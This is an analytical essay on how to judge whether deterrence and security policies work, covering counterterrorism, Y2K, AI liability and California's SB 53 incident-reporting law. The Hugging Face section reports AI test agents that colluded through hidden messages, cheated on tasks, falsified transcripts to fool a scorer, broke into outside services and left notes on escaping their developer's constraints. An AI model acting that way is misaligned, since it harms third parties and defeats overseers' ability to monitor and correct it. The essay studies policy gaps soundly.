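In *Dancing in the Dark*, Sweijs and Bertolini (2023) write that before claiming deterrence worked, an analyst should start by specifying exactly which act the policy was meant to prevent. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 looks like a failure for NATO if the aim was to stop Russia from using force against its neighbours. If the aim was to keep the war from spreading beyond Ukraine, NATO was succeeding when they wrote.

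The analyst should then show that the adversary had a motive, the means and an opportunity to attack, and explain plausibly why it would have attacked without the threat. Sweijs and Bertolini apply this to Taiwan. The United States has indicated that it would defend the island, and China has not invaded. But China's leaders may not want a war now, their forces may not be ready for such a difficult operation, or domestic problems may be occupying them. Until analysts have addressed these explanations, they can't credit American policy with preventing an invasion.

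A year without attacks is evidence that a deterrent threat worked only if the adversary had the motive, means and opportunity to attack. Suppose an adversary has all three, and its chance of attacking this year is 90% if the threat has no effect and 30% if the threat works. A year without attacks is then seven times as likely if the threat works (70% against 10%).

Analysts can sometimes find good evidence of intent. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, American intelligence saw it moving medical equipment to the border along with its troops. A force meant only to threaten would have had less need of that equipment. Sweijs and Bertolini also recommend combining statistics on many cases with close study of how leaders reached particular decisions. They accept that this can produce a plausible explanation but not proof, since nobody can rerun events to see what would have happened otherwise.

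The method depends on knowing who the adversary is. An intelligence service can study the Chinese leadership for decades, but it can't establish the motives of an unknown person who considered using an AI model to make a pathogen and decided against it.

### When the attacks never stop

Some adversaries attack so often that deterrence should show up as a decline in attacks. *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility* (Healey, 2024) gives the example of hacking by governments. State hackers break into American networks all the time, so analysts can plot how often they do it and how much harm they cause, whereas the only visible result of nuclear deterrence is that nobody launches a weapon.

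Healey would plot two curves. One covers all cyberattacks, most of them by criminals, and should fall if software and networks become harder to attack. The other covers only attacks by the governments the United States is trying to deter, chiefly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If total attacks fall but attacks by these governments don't, defences have improved but the governments are undeterred. If only the governments' attacks fall, deterrence may be working, though analysts would have to rule out other causes, such as lower international tension.

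His main example is Chinese hacking for commercial gain. After Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to limit it, the security company FireEye reported a massive reduction, which American officials later confirmed. The hacking then returned to its normal level. The graph can't show what caused the fall, but it did show that whatever had restrained China later failed.

The curves can only be as accurate as the attack counts behind them. The main academic database lists 429 state cyberattacks between 2000 and 2020. Russia's SolarWinds operation, which exploited more than 100 targets, including government agencies, would probably appear there as one incident with a severity of about 4 out of 10. Healey suggests using only three grades of severity, each far worse than the one before.

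A falling curve could also mean that the hackers have become harder to detect. Healey answers that the most damaging campaigns are usually the most obvious, and that defenders' ability to see attacks probably stays fairly steady over several years. This is more convincing for sabotage than for espionage, because victims of skilled espionage don't notice it. A real decline might also be displacement, with attackers moving to other targets. *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* (Morral and Jackson, 2009) raises this possibility about terrorism.

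Healey describes what failure would look like. The American officials who favour this strategy expect it to have a large effect, so he says anything short of a steep decline suggests it isn't working as expected. For a few targets, such as the control rooms of nuclear power plants, he would count a single intruder as a failure.

### Fines, lawsuits and insurance

Governments can also try to deter AI companies from being careless. A regulator can fine them, or the people they harm can sue. Insurance turns the risk of a lawsuit into a yearly bill, and an insurer can charge less to companies that take precautions. An article in Lawfare argues in general terms that the prospect of judgments and settlements can push AI developers towards safer practices.

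For common harms, curves like Healey's could show whether this is happening. For each type of harm, insurers could track the size of claims and how many they receive relative to how much people use the product. If claims kept rising after a new liability law, that would be weak evidence of failure by itself, because a law that makes suing easier also produces more claims, just as pilots file more incident reports when they have more reason to.

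Claims data also leave out harms that nobody can attribute to a company. American law generally requires victims to prove negligence, which *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies as one of the law's two main shortcomings for AI. Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares ordinary lawsuits with a no-fault scheme, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a scheme would probably record more harm, but a company that pays the same whether or not it was careless has less reason to be careful.

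Lebow and Stein had to look for intentions in diplomatic history, but lawsuits can also reveal them, because a court can order a company to hand over its emails. These can show whether managers delayed a product because their lawyers were worried about liability, or calculated the likely damages and released it anyway. But people sue after something has gone wrong, so the emails that reach a courtroom will come mostly from companies that the law failed to deter. To learn about the others, researchers would have to look at what companies do when nobody is suing them, for instance whether they test more or buy more insurance when the law changes. They could also survey the leading AI developers, which would be easier than surveying potential murderers because there are only a few of these companies and they employ lawyers to estimate this risk.

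A regulator that has never fined anyone is similarly hard to judge, because it may have deterred every company or never checked for violations. Its chance of catching a violation is therefore more informative than the size of its fines. That chance also matters more for deterrence, according to the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who chaired the death penalty committee. In the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*, he explains that a punishment needs to be severe enough to deter but not draconian. Fearon's argument also applies to regulators. If companies always comply after a warning letter, the regulator may be so weak that they routinely break the rules and stop only when it notices. A regulator that companies fear would send fewer letters, and a larger share would go to companies determined to resist.

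These signals are not much help with catastrophes. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that the case for liability is particularly strong for extreme risks, because nobody yet knows which precautions to prescribe and liability leaves companies free to find them. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* also favours strict liability for the most advanced systems, but points out that a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid damages for their deaths, and that nobody could sue over human extinction.

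Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion a year. Spending $3 billion a year to remove the risk would be worthwhile for the public but not for the company. Raising the damages to $100 trillion wouldn't change the company's expected loss. Insurance doesn't solve the problem either, because an insurer that covers the first $10 billion of damage has no financial reason to care about the rest.

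The company may buy the precaution anyway, since its managers presumably don't want to cause a million deaths. If it doesn't, there will probably be no outward sign. It will still pay its premiums and settle its ordinary lawsuits, and it will have a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without a disaster, compared with 100% if it had bought the precaution. This is a late failure, because the lawsuit that would expose it comes after the deaths.

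Because there is no record of catastrophes to study, researchers have asked experts for their opinions. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts in early 2025 to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The experts had little confidence that most of the measures would give developers a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and they grew more doubtful about feasibility over the rounds. They had a higher opinion of rewards for finding and disclosing risks. These ratings are forecasts and have not been tested against real events.

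Courts could try to deter AI disasters by penalizing smaller incidents. If an AI agent did minor damage because of a fault that could also have caused a disaster, a court could add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. The company could afford to pay them, so the threat would be credible. But the cheapest way to avoid them might be to prevent the minor incidents without fixing the underlying fault. Claims would then fall while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same, and regulators would lose their best warning of it.

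## What can evaluations of security policy establish about the counterfactual?

To judge whether a security policy prevented anything, an evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the policy. Nobody can observe this, so evaluators use an observable substitute, such as the same country in earlier years, another country that did less, or an attack staged by a tester. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the substitute matches the counterfactual.

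Very few researchers had checked what counterterrorism spending achieves, even though Jenkins (2014), in *How Do We Know If Security Measures Work Against Terrorists?*, put American spending on homeland security at $200 billion a year.

### Seven studies out of 20,000

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question under rules fixed in advance, so that the reviewers can't pick the studies they like. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) is a systematic review done for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that reviews research on social policy. The reviewers found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, of which 354 looked as if they might evaluate a counterterrorism measure. On closer reading, 80 seemed to contain some kind of evaluation, and 21 tested whether a measure was connected to a result, if only with a simple correlation.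 Ten used a moderately rigorous design. Three of those were medical studies, which the reviewers set aside, leaving seven.

Lum and colleagues set a moderate standard for studies, guided by the midpoint of a five-point scale on which a randomised experiment scores five. A study could meet this standard by comparing places with and without the measure, or by tracking the number of attacks over time and controlling for other influences.

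The seven studies contained 86 findings. Pooling those that reported a margin of error gave an average increase of 0.3 attacks per period (usually three months), with a 95% interval from about 1 fewer to 1.6 more. This provides no evidence that the measures, taken together, reduced terrorism. Results differed widely between measures. Fortifying embassies had no detectable effect, and attacks rose for a while after the United States bombed Libya in 1986. Metal detectors and passenger screening at airports cut hijackings by 6.3 per period, but other kinds of attack rose by 6.8. The change across all types of attack was not statistically significant.

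Lum and colleagues call their pooled figures illustrative, because the studies cover different periods and count different things. The seven studies also overlap. Five used versions of the same chronology of terrorist incidents, and the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler co-wrote three. The review is therefore much better evidence of how little anyone had published than of which measures work. Governments may have kept good evaluations secret.

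An evaluator can also reach a favourable verdict by counting only one kind of attack. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, calls airport screening "Promising" because it reduced hijackings. The rating fairly summarises the evidence on hijackings but leaves out the kidnappings and bombings.

### Fewer hijackings, more kidnappings

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by the economist William Landes found that hijackings had fallen sharply. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains that he and Sandler studied the question further because they expected terrorists to behave somewhat like a business and switch to other attacks when one kind became harder to carry out.

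Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, estimated the effects of policies on quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their vector autoregression predicts the number of each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, which allows for the usual ups and downs and for any tendency of one type to rise or fall with another. They added a variable that equals 0 before a policy begins and 1 afterwards. The counterfactual is the model's forecast with that variable left at 0. If hijackings stay below this forecast after a policy begins in 1973, the variable's coefficient measures the gap.

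*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell after airports installed metal detectors, while assassinations and other hostage-taking, such as kidnappings, increased. Landes could not have found this displacement because he counted only hijackings.

The weakness of this design is that the estimated effect of the detectors includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. Jenkins thinks that the destruction of some terrorist groups, and pressure on the states that supported them, contributed to the long decline in attacks on airliners. Counting several types of attack partly guards against this mistake. A general decline in terrorism should have reduced kidnappings too, so a fall in hijackings alone suggests a cause specific to aircraft. The evidence for displacement is weaker, because a general upsurge in terrorism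 could have increased kidnappings even if no hijackers switched to kidnapping.

The number of attacks is also a poor measure of harm. According to an article from the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that terrorists who bypassed protected buildings to attack people may have caused fewer recorded incidents but harmed more people. A policy could therefore appear successful because recorded incidents fell, even though more people died.

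### The disaster that didn't happen in 2000

Evaluators can also compare places. Dean (2017), in *Natural and Quasi-Natural Experiments to Evaluate Cybersecurity Policies*, explains that a natural experiment needs two broadly comparable groups and an event that assigns the policy to one of them more or less at random. When politicians choose who gets the policy, the result is a quasi-natural experiment, which is easier to find but less reliable. Dean's example is New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase from $4.25 to $5.05. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey with those in neighbouring Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage stayed the same. They used the change in employment in Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase.

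The Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, offered a comparison of this kind for a feared disaster. Many programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900, so people worried that power, banking and air traffic control might all fail at midnight. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion for the worldwide cost of repairs. The failures that followed were mostly small.

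Countries prepared very unequally for the Y2K bug. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, reports that Italy's official committee did not meet until February 1999, and that Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. A British task force warned travellers to avoid Italy and Germany. Yet these countries had no serious trouble, and neither did the small firms and schools that had done nothing. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted, and that organisations should have fixed only their critical systems in advance and left the rest until something failed.

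Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available in advance. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is slightly too confident, because by the reasoning behind the rule of three, a year with no failures is compatible with an expected number as high as three, and so with five or six in 2000. Five or six failures would still fall far short of the collapse people feared, unless failures at midnight would have triggered one another. Quiggin had argued in a newspaper in September 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble, so he did not invent his explanation afterwards.

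The main objection is that Italy was not really an untreated group. Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the bug, says that late starters benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected and from tools that made repairs much cheaper. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* also notes that suppliers released their patches worldwide. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, adds that large companies in Italy and Spain did prepare, even though their governments publicized the problem less. According to figures Thomas cites, the United States spent about $195 per telephone line on the problem in 1999, about twice Italy's $97, while Venezuela spent $38.

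Quiggin has two replies. The first is that if the danger lay in huge numbers of devices that each needed checking, work done in America could not have protected Italy. This is a good reply to the more alarming claims of the time. The second is that if borrowing other countries' solutions was enough, Australia should have borrowed them too, instead of spending an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. That is good advice for one country, but not every country could have waited for the others. So the comparison is decent evidence that Australia overspent, given what other countries were doing, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything.

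Some engineers could observe that counterfactual for a single machine by setting its clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system let nobody in or out. When a Swedish nuclear operator tried it in 1998, the reactor shut down. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those would have failed. Thomas reports all these cases and offers them as proof that the threat was real. They also give Quiggin some support, since faults at Kraft were rare and the reactor stopped safely. But nobody could run this test on the whole economy to find out whether thousands of minor faults would have added up to a major one.

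An organisation that waits for failures before fixing them has to know when something has failed, and in one case the failure was discovered late. After January 2000, a laboratory computer used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from tests for the risk of Down's syndrome. According to Thomas, the fault came to light only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of affected babies.

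More research might have narrowed the disagreement. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs and benefits. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, Quiggin says that hardly anyone has changed their mind. Most of the people still arguing have a stake in the answer, including Quiggin, who had predicted a non-event, and Thomas and Guenier, who had worked to prevent a disaster.

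### Mock bombs at the checkpoint

Security agencies can also test their defenses with staged attacks. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. With that sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such attempts that screeners would miss is about 88% to 99%. Real bombing attempts are too rare to have provided that estimate.

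But Jenkins points out that test teams measure detection, not deterrence. Suppose 1,000 people want to take a bomb onto an aircraft. If the checkpoint deters 900 of them and screeners catch 5% of the rest, screening stops 905 people. If the checkpoint deters nobody and screeners still catch 5%, screening stops 50. The testers would measure a 5% catch rate in both cases, so their result is no evidence about whether the checkpoint deters anyone.

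A checkpoint can do some good even when it neither deters nor detects an attacker. The "shoe bomber" of 2001 and the "underwear bomber" of 2009 both got their devices onto aircraft, which a test team would have recorded as two screening failures, but both devices malfunctioned. Jenkins argues that screening had forced terrorists to build small bombs that were easy to hide but less reliable.

Dean has a similar objection to penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a computer system. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency team got into the Pentagon's systems. Such an exercise reveals weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many real intrusions the existing defences had prevented or whether those defences were worth their price. To learn that, someone would have to compare the Pentagon with a similar organisation that lacked them.

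Still, a catch rate of 5% is strong evidence that the mechanism is failing. A checkpoint that misses nearly everything has to rely on deterrence, and people have less reason to fear it once they have read the test results in the news.

### How much would a policy have to prevent?

Some governments require estimates of how much security a measure provides, though nobody knows how to make them. A Norwegian law in force since 2019 requires a measure's cost to be in reasonable proportion to the security it provides. In *Ontological and epistemological challenges of measuring the effectiveness of urban counterterrorism measures*, Jore (2019) asks how a town planner could comply when the only sign of success is that nothing happens.

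Break-even analysis calculates how large a policy's effect would have to be to justify its cost, without estimating the actual effect. Readers then judge whether an effect of that size is plausible. John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied the method to American homeland security in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They calculated that the increase in spending since 2001, about $75 billion a year, would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than four attacks a day like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010. Few people believe that terrorists would have carried out that many attacks without the extra spending.

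For a policy against a single type of catastrophe, the calculation is

required cut in annual probability = annual cost ÷ loss from one catastrophe

Suppose a rule for AI developers costs $2 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. To break even, the rule must cut the annual probability of the catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points ($2 billion divided by $1 trillion). How hard that is depends on what the probability would be without the rule.

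| Annual risk without the rule | Annual risk at break-even | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.8% | 1% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 0% | All of it |
| 0.1% | Impossible | More than all of it |

Someone who puts the risk at 2% a year should support the rule if they expect it to remove more than a tenth of that risk. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose the rule even if it works perfectly, because the expected loss is only $1 billion a year. The calculation shows which beliefs would justify the rule. It can also show that two people disagree about the rule because they disagree about the size of the risk.

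A break-even analysis provides no evidence that a rule works. Suppose a rule must cut a 2% annual risk by 0.2 percentage points to justify its cost, and there is a 25% chance that it halves the risk and a 75% chance that it does nothing. The expected cut is 0.25 percentage points, so the rule passes, even though it is probably useless. Waiting would not settle the question in practice, because it would take about 1,130 years without an incident to reach a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a 1.8% annual risk over a 2% one.

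The answer also depends heavily on the estimated costs of the catastrophe and the rule. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the rule needs to cut the risk by only 0.002 percentage points, and supporters of almost any rule could claim that it does. If the rule also delays medical discoveries worth $8 billion a year, its total annual cost is $10 billion, and the required cut for a $1 trillion catastrophe rises to a full percentage point. The cost of such delays is easy to leave out because needless restriction is hard to see. Mueller and Stewart reached a fairly clear verdict because four attacks a day is far outside anyone's experience. For AI, serious people disagree about the annual risk by a factor of a hundred or more, so a threshold of 0.2 percentage points does little to settle whether the rule is worth its cost.

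### What carries over to AI

Natural experiments will be hard to find among the companies that train the most capable AI models, because there are so few of these companies. Suppose a government required three of six developers, chosen at random, to follow a new testing rule. Even if all three then had better safety records than any of the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six.

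The companies would not stay separate either. A developer that sells one model everywhere may well apply California's rules to its customers in Texas, and its rivals may copy its safeguards, much as Italy received patches it had not paid for. Comparing outcomes between jurisdictions would fail altogether, because they are all exposed to the same catastrophes. If an unregulated developer caused a pandemic, the disease would also spread to people in the jurisdiction with the strictest rules.

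These designs are more promising for the thousands of organisations that use AI. Australia planned to offer companies cybersecurity "health checks", and Dean suggests holding a lottery for a limited number of places and following both winners and losers. A government could offer help with securing AI systems in the same way and learn whether the help reduces break-ins, which are common enough to count. But it could not assume that the same help would stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a leading developer's model.

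Time-series analysis requires a stable baseline. Enders and Sandler had five years of data from before the metal detectors arrived, but AI models change so much in five years that the early figures are of little use for predicting later ones. The method could still detect a sudden change in a frequent harm, such as fraud, if someone counts it every week. The analyst would also have to count misuse of other companies' models, because a drop at one company might only mean that the misuse had moved to another.

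Covert testing suits AI better, since a tester can attack a safeguard thousands of times without waiting for a criminal. These tests can directly measure a mechanism's failures but, as at airports, they can't measure deterrence. Break-even analysis can be done immediately because it needs no record of past events, but for the same reason it can't establish what a policy has achieved.

More studies don't necessarily produce more knowledge. In *Dealing with uncertainty*, van Um and Pisoiu found many more evaluations of counterterrorism published since the Campbell review, but they think the field suffers from an "illusion of knowledge". Researchers had concentrated on Israel, Britain and the United States, and on a few controversial measures such as targeted killing. They also judged success by different criteria. A researcher who counted dead militants could call a drone campaign a success,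 while another who counted civilian deaths or new recruits could call it a failure. Some claimed that a policy was effective without giving any criteria.

Van Um and Pisoiu propose separating three levels. For a law that freezes terrorists' assets, they would ask whether officials put the law into effect, whether the money was frozen and the groups ran short of funds, and whether violence fell. These levels correspond closely to compliance, mechanism and outcome. Without a distinction like this, one study of an AI law could count published safety frameworks, another could count blocked requests for help with weapons, and both could report that the law was "effective". Sobol and Moncrieff (2023) are more hopeful. In *Evidence of Counterterrorism Effectiveness in Theory and Practice*, they argue that evaluations can be useful without being complex, and that clearer goals and better models of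 how a measure is supposed to work would help.

Clearer goals don't solve what van Um and Pisoiu call the attribution problem. While Israel was killing militant leaders, it was also setting up roadblocks, raiding Palestinian cities and building a separation wall. A fall in attacks could have come from any of these policies, or from militants saving their resources for something bigger. A government that introduces a reporting law, a testing rule and a licence for AI developers in the same year will have the same trouble working out which made a difference.

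## What do disclosure and incident-reporting laws reveal when they fail?

Disclosure laws require AI developers to tell the public or the government about the risks of their models. Some failures of these laws are easy to see, but others are hidden because the laws rely on companies to notice and report their own accidents. If a company misses an accident or keeps quiet about it, the government gets the same information as it would from a company that had no accidents.

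California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The law sets no safety standards of its own and only requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), described this approach as "very light-touch".

### How SB 53 works

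The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. Whenever they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

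Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers or violations.

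According to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the statute exempts the incident reports, internal risk summaries and employees' reports from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report can include only anonymised and aggregated information.

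### What counts as a critical safety incident

A developer has to report an event only if it fits one of four definitions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its file of numbers), or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
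4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

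The first three definitions require actual harm, so they give little early warning. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report under the first definition until somebody was hurt. If a developer lost control of a model and it caused $900 million of damage but injured nobody, the second and third definitions would not apply. Only the fourth covers a near miss, and the developer is the first to judge whether its own model's behaviour shows a "materially increased" risk.

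Late amendments produced some of these limits. According to the Assembly committee, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by restricting some categories of incident to those that result in harm. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A narrow definition can help because an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But it also means the state has no right to be told about most of the events it could learn from.

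The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 53 with newer laws in New York and Illinois, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, also covers large developers, and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

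The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach can therefore count as a serious incident in Europe even if it injures nobody.

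These differences in deadline matter less than they seem to, because in California and under the European code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns of the incident. A company that never notices an incident therefore can't miss the deadline.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

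OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit didn't give a way in. Many of these agents started looking for ways to cheat.

The agents all installed software from a shared store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On July 8 one of them began leaving messages there by creating new folders. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way, so they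 organised large projects to fool it. One of these projects turned into the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11 and involved about 700 agents. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, and the flags the agents already had would have been enough.

In a letter to OpenAI based on press reports, fifteen state attorneys general described how the attack came to light (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion by itself and told the FBI. OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped, and only afterwards worked out that its own models were responsible. There had been warnings, including notes that one agent left, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging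 Face hack*).

METR's account is good evidence of what the agents did, though it has gaps. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report mentions every important removal. The agreed scope also excluded earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. The report therefore doesn't establish why OpenAI failed to notice the attack, which is the most important question for judging a reporting law.

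A fast report may be a poor one. The attorneys general wrote in early August that the agents had wanted to steal an answer key, and Hugging Face's investigation had suggested the same. Three weeks later, METR concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. A company that reported such an incident within 72 hours would probably get the motive wrong. SB 53 lets developers amend their reports but doesn't require them to.

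### Below the threshold

California officials said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first and third definitions, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the second.

It is less clear whether the fourth definition applies. The agents researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exemption for evaluations might not apply. But the agents were trying to deceive a scorer, which may not count as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", and someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased the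 risk of a catastrophe. If a company decides that the definition doesn't apply, it doesn't file a report, and SB 53 has no routine procedure for checking that decision.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI also asked California to go further, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as break-ins. One executive interviewed for the article suspected a commercial motive, since smaller rivals would struggle to pay for such monitoring. Even if so, the proposal addresses a real gap, because a wider definition would not have produced a report in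 July as long as OpenAI didn't know about the attack.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16 under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, two general laws that long predate SB 53. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

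*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had made public only 27 cases of agents escaping its control during tests, although it admitted to more than 80 when investigators asked. SB 53 had not brought the larger number to light. Even that number may be incomplete, since *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet.

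### If the victim had been inside the company

This failure of coverage became visible because the agents attacked another company. Hugging Face had its own security staff and good reason to report the attack, and it would have done so without SB 53. Once the attack was public, anyone could compare it with the published definitions and see that the law did not cover it.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's computers, no outside company would have called the FBI. OpenAI would have had to find the intrusion itself, and the attorneys general believe that it had already overlooked several warnings. Even if OpenAI had found it, SB 53 would not have required an incident report. The quarterly summary of internal risks might have mentioned the attack, but only the Office of Emergency Services would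 have read it. Members of the public can also report incidents to that office, but they would have had to know about the attack first.

OpenAI could have told the public anyway, but if the complaint is right, it had disclosed about a third of the incidents it knew of (27 of more than 80). It probably discloses a smaller share in normal times, because Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described the company as revealing more rogue activity in the autumn, when regulators were already asking questions. The other 50 or so incidents are the best available evidence of what happens when there is no outside victim. The public learned that they existed because Bonta was investigating the incident that did have one.

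How soon a gap in the law becomes visible can therefore depend on whom the agents happen to attack. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. According to the attorneys general's letter, the agents got into four other services using logins they had found online. A small business with no security team might never have noticed such a break-in.

### Two ways to receive no reports

The first yearly report from the Office of Emergency Services may well contain very few incidents, or none. Its readers should remember that

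reports = incidents × share detected × share reported

The share of detected incidents that gets reported depends on how many fit the legal definition and on whether companies file when they should. The table shows two invented industries.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents a year | 0.5 | 20 |
| Share that companies detect | 80% | 10% |
| Share of detected incidents that they report | 50% | 10% |
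| Expected reports a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a year with no reports | 82% | 82% |

(The last row assumes that incidents happen independently and at a steady rate.) Industry B has 40 times as many incidents as industry A, but a year without reports is equally likely in both. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the absence of reports is no evidence about whether California's industry is like A or B.

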